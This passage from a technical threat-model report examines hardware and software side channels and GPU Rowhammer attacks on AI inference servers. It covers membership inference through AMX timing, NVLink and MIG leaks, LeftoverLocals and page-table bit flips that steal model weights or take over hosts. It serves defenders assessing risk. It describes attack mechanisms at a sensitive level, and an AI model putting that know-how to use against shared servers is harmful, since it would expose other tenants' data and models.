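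Serving software causes much larger timing differences than power gating. For example, a service that already has the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt can skip that part of prefill. For a 70-billion-weight model, prefill takes about two operations per weight per token, so 1,000 tokens take 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, skipping them saves 0.14 seconds, 14,000 times as long as AMX's slowest wake-up. If the service shares its cache between customers, one customer can infer from a fast answer that another recently sent the same text. Kalyanapu and colleagues include such cache reuse in their list of code that can leak information through timing.

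Software causes this leak by skipping work, so it can appear on any accelerator. The operator can remove it by keeping each customer's cache separate. A threat model should list it apart from hardware leaks, because neither separate caches nor a firmware update for power gating would fix both kinds.

Some leaks have both causes. In one of the researchers' transformers, which can skip its later layers, the total response time differed by about 500,000 cycles depending on whether the input came from the training data. Much of that difference presumably comes from the skipped layers. An operator can hide the difference by delaying the faster answers, but that doesn't stop an attacker who runs code on the same CPU core.

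### Sharing a CPU core with a model

An operating system switches a core between programs many times a second. In the local version of GATEBLEED, the attacker's program times its own AMX multiplication during its turns on the core. The multiplication is fast if the model has just used AMX and slow if it has not. The attacker needs no administrator rights and never looks at the model's output.

Kalyanapu and colleagues used this signal for membership inference, determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of cancer patients, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, and some networks save time by stopping early when they are confident. The researchers built a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. When it stopped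 early, AMX went idle and the attacker's later multiplications were slow.

The attack classified 81% of inputs correctly. It recognized 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the other inputs. If only 1 in 100 candidate records were in the training data, fewer than 5% of the records it flagged would be training examples.

The test model was also small. By its published dimensions, its layers contain about 9 million weights, although a results table in a later article, *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), labels it a billion-parameter model. *GATEBLEED* also describes the experiment differently, attributing the 81% to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its subnetworks, or "experts". This model had two experts of different depths, and the researchers arranged for most training examples to go to the smaller one. They call the resulting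 accuracies upper bounds.

The attack could also identify which expert had run. Its accuracy was 100% when the experts differed by at least eight layers, but fell to 69% at three layers and 46% at two, which is no better than guessing. In well-known mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, all experts are the same size, so an attacker would have little to measure.

Hiding a model's confidence scores, a standard defense against membership inference, doesn't help here because the attacker never uses them. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, the update removes only the deepest power-saving stages, which weakens the remote attack but leaves the local one working. They recommend resetting AMX whenever the core switches programs, which uses 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates. A provider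 that never puts two customers on the same core avoids the local attack without changing AMX.

### Neighbors connected by NVLink

A co-tenant may share a server with the victim but use different GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether NVLink leaks information to a co-tenant in this position. They used two older systems, a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s.

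One study found that programs sharing a GPU link can leak information in two ways. First, they slow each other down, and a transfer of just 4 bytes by one program delayed the other's transfer by more than 10%. Second, some of NVIDIA's performance counters, which help developers tune their programs, added up the traffic of every program on a link, so a spy could see how much data the victim moved, when, and in which direction.

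Inside a single virtual machine, the spy used these signals to recognize which of 18 programs was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. The spy's F1 score combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds, and 100% is perfect. With the victim's program on two GPUs, timing alone gave a score of 83% on the DGX-1 and 97% on the Google machine. On the Google machine, the score fell to 73% when the program used all eight GPUs. Adding the counters raised most of the scores, to as much as 98%.

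The cross-VM result is more surprising because the victim's data didn't travel over the link that the spy was watching. The victim used Blender, a graphics program, to draw one of 50 cartoon characters, and the spy, in another virtual machine, identified the character with an F1 score of 89%. The spy's counter showed a pattern that matched the victim's activity, and the researchers don't explain why.

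This attack depends on the counters. A 2019 NVIDIA driver update can restrict access to them, so the attacker installs an older driver. The victim's driver makes no difference. The attacker may not need a very old driver, though. The Google machine ran version 525.125.06, from 2023, and the restriction is optional, so someone who administers a virtual machine may be able to leave it off. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on customers having recent drivers.

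There are stronger reasons to doubt that the attack works against a typical AI service today. Both virtual machines ran inside one rented machine, so the test doesn't show that Google would connect two customers' GPUs in this way. The researchers left for future work both the third generation of NVLink and NVSwitch, a chip that connects the GPUs in many newer servers. None of their victims was a large language model, and they did not try to recover the sizes of a network's layers, let alone its weights. The company in the earlier example uses a public architecture, so a neighbor with this signal would learn little beyond when the company's GPUs are exchanging data.

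### PAGE404 and the shared driver

Tenants in separate MIG instances share one GPU and often one driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues obtained all of *PAGE404*'s results on language models through the driver, although the paper is best known for the GH200's page-migration counters.

The counter attack works against a narrow range of victims. The GH200 has 256 counters in eight sets of 32, each tracking a 2 MB region of host memory. A program that keeps its data in GPU memory hardly uses them. The researchers had to change how their ten test programs allocate memory so that the programs would use the counters.

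The second channel works against more programs. When a page of memory is due to move to the GPU, the driver has to handle the request, which takes longer if the driver is busy with another tenant. The spy reads a page repeatedly and counts how many reads it can make after the move is due but before it happens, normally 20 to 30. Starting a GPU program, loading a model and shutting down each keep the driver busy in a characteristic way. From about 48 seconds of measurements, the spy could identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94%. The score was about the same for 25 other GPU programs and 89% for 25 CPU programs, so even a tenant that isn't using the GPU can leak information.

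An attacker would normally have to train the classifier on one machine and use it on another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained theirs on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one from the provider Lambda that had a different driver version. Accuracy dropped to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models.

The length estimate, which had an average error of 4.6 tokens, comes from a much smaller test in which one model, Gemma 3 1B, answered 20 prompts one at a time. The spy estimated the total number of input and output tokens from the time until the program shut down. The prompts contained only 8 to 18 tokens and the answers 9 to 128, so the result almost entirely reflects the length of the answer.

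The model was also slow, taking about 39 seconds to write 128 tokens, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to roughly 1.5 seconds. The same timing error on a service that produces 100 tokens per second would put the estimate off by about 150 tokens. A production service also keeps its model loaded between requests, so it wouldn't produce the shutdown signal that marked the end of each answer.

These results fit NVIDIA's view that the leak is coarse, since the researchers did not recover any prompt text or model weights. Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that the leak could become finer. Because one counter covers 2 MB and the system allocates memory in 64 KB pages, an attacker and a victim can own different pages that share a counter. The attacker could bring the counter close to its threshold, let the victim run, and then estimate to within 5% how many times the victim had accessed its page.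 The researchers describe this as a future attack and did not use it against a real application. Even an exact count would show only how often a program read a region of memory, not what was stored there.

NVIDIA's other argument, that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, is less convincing. The researchers found that most of the delay comes from the driver's work queue and locks rather than from the link. They also note that tenants on a server with several GH200s can affect each other through the driver without sharing a physical link. Keeping untrusted tenants off the same NVLink therefore doesn't necessarily close the leak, and a provider also has to keep them off the same driver.

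The leak matters mainly to a company that keeps its choice of model secret.

### A leak through MIG's cache partitions

Because MIG partitions the L2 cache, one tenant shouldn't be able to push another's data out. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on an H100, except for a full flush when a program shuts down. It also found that tenants can affect each other through memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, a barrier in one instance slows certain reads in all the others by less than 1%, about ten cycles in 1,600, but the timing of one type of read is steady enough for a spy to detect the slowdown.

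Ordinary AI programs rarely contain their own barriers, but a GPU issues them every time a program launches a kernel (a piece of work, such as a matrix multiplication, that the CPU sends to the GPU). One answer from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, required about 19,000 launches. The spy can therefore track the timing of the victim's work. Prefill has long kernels launched far apart, while decode has many short kernels in quick succession.

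Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94%. They also measured how long decode lasted, which reveals the length of the answer. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate, and very difficult for Llama-3.2 1B because its prefill was too short.

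This result on length is stronger than *PAGE404*'s, and the H100 is a much more common GPU than the GH200. The attacker still learns nothing about the wording of an answer. The lengths of a prompt and its answer can hint at the type of task, since a summary usually has a long input and a short output.

The precise length estimates require the victim to process one request at a time. Busy services process many requests in a batch, so a spy would see several answers end without knowing which user each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that MIG customers are more likely to run small services without batching, but a provider that serves many users from one MIG instance is less exposed. Other tenants also add noise. With two more programs launching 3,000 kernels per second, the capacity of a covert channel based on the same effect fell from 1,570 to 770 bits per second.

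The attack also worked on the H200, but on the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel doesn't trigger these barriers, so the spy couldn't follow the victim's work. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which weakens the signal, but gave no details of any fix for the H100 and H200. AMD's MI300X can also be partitioned, but Gu and colleagues didn't have access to one. AMD did its own investigation of the attack and said it would advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels.

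NVIDIA's confidential computing documentation lists cache side channels as mitigated when a TEE uses a MIG instance. Gu and colleagues could not test this because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for that combination when they wrote their paper. Someone reviewing a product advertised with both features should ask whether the vendor has tested for cache side channels on the exact GPU and driver it sells.

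In both *Behind Bars* and *PAGE404*, the classifier chose from a list of 20 models it had been trained on, but a real victim may be running a model outside that list. A fine-tuned model usually has the same layers as the model it came from, so the two would probably look alike to the classifier. The models tested were also small (the largest in *PAGE404* had about 3 billion weights), although this matters less for MIG because very large models don't fit in one instance.

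### Other parts that tenants share

Tenants in separate MIG instances also share other parts of the GPU and its software. Gu and colleagues review several earlier attacks on these parts. Miao, Zhang and colleagues found more in *Veiled Pathways* (2024). Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a 2026 attack called MIGraine.

| Shared part | What researchers showed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB on the A100 generation | Identifying a victim's image-recognition network | Works only while the model is loading; NVIDIA says it fixed this in the H100 generation |
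| PCIe link to the host | Learning about a victim's neural network from its traffic | Needs a victim that is training, or a model too large for GPU memory; other devices add noise |
| GPU memory's clock frequency | A covert channel that works even when each tenant has separate memory | Needs a cooperating sender |
| Handling of page faults (requests for data that is not yet in GPU memory) | A leak between MIG instances, even when each is a separate vGPU | Needs a victim that causes page faults |

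The PCIe result shows that the leak depends on the operator's settings. If a model fits entirely in GPU memory, inference sends little data over PCIe, and an attacker watching that link can observe almost nothing. If the operator saves money by keeping part of the model or its KV cache in host memory, inference sends more data over the link, and the attacker can learn from that traffic.

On machines where vGPU is available, an operator could try to defend against *PAGE404* by using it to give each tenant a separate driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays might then reappear in the software that manages the vGPUs, but they have not tested this. MIGraine shows that separate vGPUs don't stop every leak of this kind.

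Virtual GPUs can also leak information through their hardware. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked the TLBs of virtualized NVIDIA GPUs by filling the TLB and later checking which entries the victim had displaced. From another virtual machine, they could detect hidden opponents in a video game and recognize web pages that a victim visited on a virtual desktop. The victims used the GPU for graphics, so the results don't show what the same method would reveal about a language model. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a side channel on GPUs with GDDR that leaks information through a memory feature that defends against Rowhammer.

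No single setting removes all of these leaks. A provider can give each customer a whole GPU, which leaves NVLink and PCIe as the main shared parts. When customers do share a GPU, the published attacks mostly reveal which workload is running and how long its answers are. None of the MIG attacks described here copied a model's weights. That would take a stronger method, such as corrupting the GPU's page tables.

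### LeftoverLocals

One attack, LeftoverLocals, let a co-tenant read text. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published it in January 2024, and it affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratchpad called local memory, which the affected GPUs did not clear between programs. An attacker's program on the same GPU could read data the victim's program had left there. The researchers used this data and their knowledge of the open model the victim was running to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected.

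Apple fixed the problem in its M3 and A17 chips, but some older devices were still vulnerable when the researchers published. Qualcomm released new firmware for some of its chips, and Imagination released a fixed driver. AMD announced an optional driver mode that clears local memory and stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time. Customers who share an affected AMD GPU should ask whether their provider has turned this mode on.

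## Corrupting GPU memory with ordinary user code

Rowhammer lets an attacker change another program's memory, not just observe its effects. Between August 2025 and August 2026, five papers described Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA graphics cards, and each undermined an assumption that threat models relied on. In all five, the attacker only needs to run ordinary programs on the machine, without administrator rights.

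*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to flip bits in a graphics card's own memory, and it used the flips to ruin the accuracy of neural networks. In 2026, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al.), *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown et al.) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo et al.) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. All three went on to control the host's memory as well. ECC would have stopped these four attacks, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then took over a host with ECC turned on.

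| Attack | Attacker's position | GPUs with flips | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Takes turns with the victim on one GPU | A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Image models lose nearly all their accuracy |
| GPUBreach | User of the machine, or a container on the same GPU | A6000 | Off | On | Control of all GPU memory, then of the host |
| GDDRHammer | User of the machine | A6000 | Off | Off | Control of all GPU and host memory |
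| GeForge | User of the machine | RTX 3060, A6000 | Off | Off | Control of all GPU memory, then of the host |
| GPUThor, without ECC | User of the machine or co-tenant | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory in about a minute |
| GPUThor, double flip | Unprivileged user, with no other tenants | A6000 | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | Unprivileged user, with no other tenants | A6000 | On | On | Control of the host |

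All of these cards use GDDR6 memory. Every attack worked on the A6000, so the results became more severe because the attacks improved, not because the hardware changed.

### Eight flips on one card

Memory chips regularly restore the charge in every row, about every 23 milliseconds on the A6000. To flip a bit, an attacker has to activate a nearby row at least 12,300 times within that period. The chips also have a built-in defense that detects frequently activated rows and restores their neighbors early. *GPUHammer* got past it by repeatedly activating decoy rows alongside the real one until the defense could no longer track them all. It used many GPU threads at once to activate the rows fast enough.

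The researchers searched four banks (separate sections of memory), about 1% of the card's 48 GB, for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. The same search found none on an A100, which uses HBM2e, or on a laptop RTX 3080, which uses GDDR6.

They then attacked five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. The attacker's program released a piece of memory containing a weak bit, and a memory manager common in machine learning reassigned it directly to the victim. Two of the four flips they tried landed on a weight's highest exponent bit, the bit that turned 0.5 into 32,768 in the earlier example. Either flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image model, from 80% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough on average. The other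 two flips landed on less important bits and barely changed the accuracy. None of the eight flips could hit the corresponding bit of a 32-bit weight.

In 2025, one could reasonably treat GPU Rowhammer as a threat only to the correctness of results, and only where strangers took turns on a GPU with ECC off. Turning ECC on took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which the researchers considered an acceptable tradeoff for stopping the attack.

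### Reading and changing everything on the GPU

Each entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page of memory. If a flip changes that number, the program's next access goes to a different page. In the page-table attacks, the attacker arranges for that page to contain another part of their own page table. They can then write any page number there to read or change anything in GPU memory, without any more flips.

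The flip is usable only if it is in the right part of an entry. *GPUBreach* searched an A6000 for 21 hours and found 34 flips, nine of them usable. With a usable flip, the rest of the attack took 17 seconds on average. Weak bits differ from card to card, so the attacker has to search the victim's GPU.

Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, so the attacker can't copy the whole memory in time and has to guess which pages will contain it. The attack recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. On a busy server, the attacker could keep trying, although each success exposes only the data that the stolen key protects.

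Model weights are an easier target because they stay in the same place for as long as the service runs. The researchers copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters, some 16 GB each, in around a minute and a half. That is about 180 MB per second, more than 160,000 times the rate of the covert channel between MIG instances on the GH200. They used the stolen weights only to identify which of four model families the victim's model belonged to, and left rebuilding a working copy to future research. If the model's architecture is public, rebuilding it would probably mostly require putting the layers back in order.

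Write access also lets an attacker tamper with the GPU's program code. This is harder to notice than altered weights, which an operator can detect by comparing checksums, because GPU users can't normally inspect the code in the GPU's memory. The researchers looked for a weak point in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which contained 5,436 branch instructions (points where a program chooses what to do next). Disabling branches at random achieved nothing in 1,000 attempts. In less than two hours, a systematic search found a single branch that, when disabled, reduced the accuracy of all five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models kept running and produced answers in the usual format, and their speed changed by less than 7%.

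### From the GPU to the host

A page-table entry also records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who controls the page table can change this setting and make the GPU read or write host memory, within the IOMMU's limits.

With the IOMMU off, the GPU can reach all of the host's memory. The attacker can then edit the operating system's record of a program's privileges and become the administrator, or "root". Wan and colleagues and *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge, state that GeForge reaches host memory without an IOMMU. *GPUThor* describes both GDDRHammer and GeForge as working with the IOMMU disabled.

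With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the host memory that its driver has made available to it. *GPUBreach* shows that an attacker can still compromise the host through that memory. The driver reads messages from it and trusts them, because normally only the GPU's own control hardware writes them. An altered message made the driver write past the end of a buffer, which eventually gave the attacker root access. The attacker also needs to know certain addresses in the operating system's memory, which *GPUBreach* assumes have leaked through another side channel.

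Both IOMMU settings are realistic. NVIDIA and AMD recommend turning the IOMMU on, but *GPUThor* notes that Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, often leaves it off by default. A threat model that assumed it was on would therefore have been wrong about many workstations in 2026. Where the IOMMU was on, it would have blocked the route to the host used by GDDRHammer and GeForge, but not the one used by GPUBreach.

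The route through the driver depends on software errors, which NVIDIA can fix with an update. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver didn't check what it read from the GPU, and the exploit worked on a wide range of driver versions. It also worked with simulated bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, two GPUs where the researchers had seen no real flips. If someone finds a way to flip bits on those GPUs, the rest of the attack already works. Anyone who relies on the IOMMU should record the driver version and ask NVIDIA whether that version fixes these errors.

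The term "host" can be misleading here. GPUBreach concentrates on GPUs attached directly to a computer or shared between containers, where root access exposes everyone who uses the machine. But a customer who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU already administers that virtual machine, and the GPU driver runs inside it. Taking over the driver would not by itself give the customer control of the provider's machine. The more likely attackers are other users of a shared workstation or cluster, hostile containers on the same GPU, and intruders who have broken into a low-privilege service.

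Whether GPUBreach works also depends on how customers share the GPU. It can work between programs that take turns on a GPU or share it through MPS. It does not work when several vGPUs take turns, because that setup disables a memory feature the attack needs. The researchers list whether it works under MIG as unknown. *GPUHammer* argues that MIG prevents one customer from corrupting another's data because it keeps their data in separate memory banks. That argument covers direct damage to another customer's weights, but none of these papers tested whether a customer could corrupt its own page table and then reach memory outside its MIG instance.

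### Why ECC fixes one flip and can miss three

To correct one flip and detect two, the simplest code stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

- One flip can turn 0000 into 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores 0000.
- Two flips can turn 0000 into 0011. This is equally close to both, so the hardware reports an error that it can't correct.
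- Three flips can turn 0000 into 0111. This is closer to 1111, so the hardware "corrects" the last bit and returns a 1 instead of a 0.

Real codes need far fewer extra bits. *GPUThor* infers from its experiments that NVIDIA uses about one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This code has the same weakness, because three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern. In *GPUThor*'s test, the hardware responded to a triple flip by flipping a fourth bit and counting the result as a successful correction.

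ECC therefore works only if flips are so rare that two or more almost never fall in the same group. If n flips fall at random among N groups, about n²/(2N) groups will contain two. ECC looked like a complete defense against GPUHammer because the attack caused only eight flips. The A6000's four banks contain about 33.6 million 16-byte groups, so eight random flips would produce about 8²/(2 × 33.6 million), or 0.000001, groups with two flips.

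Later attacks found many more flips. Hu and colleagues averaged 129 per bank on the A6000, about 64 times as many as GPUHammer, although GPUThor's comparison table lists 94.8. Unlike the other teams, they tested 25 cards, and they found that nearly all of the A6000s were vulnerable. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on the A6000, which it calls the "RTX 6000".

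*GPUThor* produced far more bit flips than earlier attacks, which spent most of their time on decoy rows, partly because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row. Lin and colleagues prevented this merging, which let them hit the rows that cause flips 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card. These rates are extrapolated from four banks per card, which together hold between a quarter and half a gigabyte. The best published attack on ordinary DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

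On the A6000, the four banks had 57,247 flips, about 7,000 times as many as in GPUHammer, so the expected number of double flips was about 50 million times higher. The formula predicts 49 double flips, and the researchers found 53. Across all four cards, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

### Taking over a host with ECC on

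The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let them enable ECC. They found 94 double flips and one triple flip in four banks. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported two triple flips that ECC had miscorrected, but in the paper both occurred on the A5000 with ECC off.

ECC detects a double flip, but the attacker's program keeps running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted page table during that time. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in a usable position. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needs less than a millisecond to gain root access to the host, and keeps that access after the GPU crashes. With the IOMMU on, the attacker would have to go through the driver as GPUBreach does, and 10 milliseconds is too short to do that directly.

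A triple flip doesn't crash the GPU, so the attacker has as much time as the driver exploit needs. Lin and colleagues used the triple flip they had found to gain root access while both ECC and the IOMMU were enabled.

This is the most serious result in the five papers, but it depends on one triple flip on one card. If flips were independent, the expected number of triple flips in those four banks would be n³/6N², or about 0.03. Either the researchers were lucky or flips tend to cluster. An attacker with a different A6000 might have to search many of its 384 banks, and searching each one takes about a day per data pattern.

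Preparation is slow even when usable bit flips exist. The GPU replaces a memory row with a spare after an error it can't correct, so the attacker has to find the weak bits without triggering one. This took about four days on the A6000, and the takeover itself then took less than two minutes. The attacker also had to predict where the GPU would place its page tables. The researchers assumed no other tenants, which makes the placement predictable, so they have not shown that the attack works on a shared GPU.

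ECC greatly slowed the attack in *GPUThor*, although the paper concludes that ECC is "easily bypassed". The whole attack on the A6000, including the search for a usable flip, took 1.1 minutes with ECC off and about four days with it on. ECC also made the attacker depend on much rarer flips. It no longer justifies leaving Rowhammer out of a threat model for these cards, but it still stops an attacker who has only a few hours.

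### Crashing the GPU on purpose

An attacker who only wants to stop a service can use any double flip. On the tested cards, a single one ends every program on the GPU, and the operator has to reset it. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an average of 23.5 of these errors in a day of hammering, or one every 24/23.5 = 1.02 hours. Lin and colleagues assume that each repair takes 0.3 hours, a figure from a study of data-center GPUs. The GPU is therefore out of service for

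0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7%

of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day.

TechRadar reported one reset every two hours, which would reduce downtime to 13%. For the A5000, the researchers estimate one error every 20 minutes. The same formula gives 47% downtime, but they could not test that card with ECC on.

The 22.7% figure assumes that the attacker gets back onto the same GPU after every repair. The researchers also used a tool to stop the GPU from replacing faulty rows, which an unprivileged attacker couldn't do. Normally, the GPU replaces them from eight spare rows in each bank. After the ninth error in a bank, it runs out of spares and marks itself as eligible for warranty replacement, which happened within 18 hours in the test. From then on, the same weak bits cause the same error even after a reset. An attacker who knew the location of those bits could probably crash the GPU again soon after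 each repair, so downtime could be much higher than 22.7%. An operator who monitors the GPU's status would presumably remove it before that, and would lose a card instead of several hours a day.

The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an error to the program that caused it, so one tenant's double flip shouldn't stop other tenants' programs. This doesn't protect against triple flips, because the hardware doesn't detect them as fatal errors.

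### Cards without known flips

The largest AI services mostly run on GPUs with HBM, and none of the five papers reports a bit flip on such a GPU. *GPUHammer* found none on an A100 with HBM2e, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30 with HBM2. *GPUThor* also found no flips on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4, the L40 and Ada-generation workstation cards.

An operator can't infer from a GPU's generation alone whether the card is vulnerable. GPUThor's main text describes all the GDDR6 cards it tested from one family of Ampere chips as vulnerable, but its appendix lists two more cards from that family, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, that had no bit flips. Different memory chips or built-in defenses could explain the difference.

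These negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The A100 test used an attack that found only eight bit flips on the A6000, where later work found tens of thousands in the same amount of memory. The A30 test used the much stronger attack but covered only 1 GB of memory. Neither study tested an H100, H200 or B200.

Rowhammer can also flip bits in HBM. Laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer* did so in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. GPUThor can activate a row of GDDR6 up to 110,000 times between refreshes. If a GPU can hammer HBM at anything like that rate, the higher threshold would not protect it. A better built-in defense might, as might the error correction inside newer HBM chips, which can hide single flips from the attacker. GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, also has error correction inside the chip. Lin and colleagues expect it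 to make attacks harder but not impossible, since multiple flips have already defeated similar correction in DDR5, the current main memory for CPUs.

For now, a threat model can reasonably exclude Rowhammer on HBM GPUs if it states that no attack published up to August 2026 had demonstrated it. The evidence doesn't support the much stronger claim that HBM is not vulnerable.

### NVIDIA's notices and the researchers' advice

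The GPUHammer team reported its findings to NVIDIA in January 2025, and NVIDIA published a security notice that July. The notice recommends ECC as the main defense. *GPUBreach* reports that the notice also indicates that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. Researchers have found bit flips on far fewer cards. When the GPUBreach team reported its attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice. Google paid the team a $600 reward.

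NVIDIA received a report of GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and asked the researchers to keep the attack secret until August 25, when it planned to publish another notice. Anyone relying on a vendor's statement that its GPUs "follow NVIDIA's Rowhammer guidance" should check which notice the vendor means, because the July 2025 advice predates every attack on page tables and on ECC.

Turning ECC on is still a sensible first step, but not every customer can do it. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the provider used in GPUThor offered no way to turn it on. A customer renting one of these cards should ask about the setting, since the attack takes about a minute without ECC.

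Most of the researchers' other advice is for manufacturers. *GPUThor* recommends codes that can correct several bit flips, and memory that counts how often each row is activated. *GPUBreach* recommends that NVIDIA's driver keep page tables away from users' data and check everything it reads from the GPU. The driver changes could reach existing cards through an update, but the memory defenses would probably require new hardware.

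Operators can also watch for attacks by looking for sudden increases in the GPU's error count, because hammering with ECC on produces many corrected errors. The four-day preparation gives them time to notice. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the GPU's record of replaced rows doesn't include triple flips. An alert based only on a large total could therefore miss an attack. Checking the rate of new errors from the start would work better.

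The company in the earlier example rents whole GPUs with HBM and ECC, so it can list Rowhammer under exclusions and review the entry when someone publishes a new attack. If it moved its model to cheaper A6000 cards and let customers run their own containers on them, it would have to assume that any customer might read the model's weights, alter its answers or take over the machine.

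## Data-center operators, technicians and suppliers

A host's administrator has access to nearly everything on the server, and so usually doesn't need to infer secrets from timing or corrupt memory to reach them, as a co-tenant does.

### What an administrator can read without a TEE

A cloud provider's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Without a TEE, the hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory, so an administrator can copy prompts as they arrive, answers before they leave, and any login keys or KV caches in main memory. The customer's software runs on top of the hypervisor and cannot reliably detect the copying.

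The GPU's memory is equally exposed, because the host can reach it over PCIe through address ranges called base address registers (BARs). In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues explain that when confidential computing is off, administrators can use BARs to freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. TunnelS, an attack that Jain and colleagues cite, copies the GPU's memory while the PCIe link is idle, so the service keeps running normally.

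Administrators can also write to this memory, so they can change a model's weights without using Rowhammer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists stealing models and manipulating answers among the attacks that cloud providers and cluster administrators could carry out.

An attacker can gain much of an insider's power without working for the provider. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns that a BMC login gives full access to everything in the server, including firmware updates and power control. A threat model that trusts the provider's staff should still cover what happens if someone steals one of their passwords.

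An attacker with physical access to a server may not need a login. In 2021, the Hermes attack showed that someone can rebuild a neural network exactly just by recording PCIe traffic, without running any code on the GPU or the host. The attack used a PCIe analyzer, which engineers routinely use to debug new hardware. With a language model, the attacker has to be recording when the service starts, because that is when the weights cross PCIe.

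Encrypting the PCIe link stops the original Hermes attack. But Jain and colleagues report that most inference still runs without confidential computing, so only customers who have enabled it are protected from this attack.

### NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing

NVIDIA's design assumes that the attacker controls the host. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker may control the hypervisor and the startup firmware, read the host's memory, tamper with PCIe traffic, log in to the BMC, try to replace the GPU's firmware, or unplug the GPU. The customer has to trust NVIDIA, the CPU's maker and the software inside the customer's virtual machine.

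The GPU feature works only with a CPU TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Data usually passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared staging area that anyone who controls the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first.

For this step NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that combines a key with a counter that changes for every message, so two identical messages look different on the wire. Each message also carries a tag that only someone with the key can compute, which lets the receiver reject a message that an attacker has altered. The receiver also keeps its own count, so it rejects an old message that is sent again.

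The protection differs between paths and between GPU generations.

| Path or memory | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted in the multi-GPU mode |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Blocked from the host, not encrypted | Blocked from the host, apparently not encrypted |
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |

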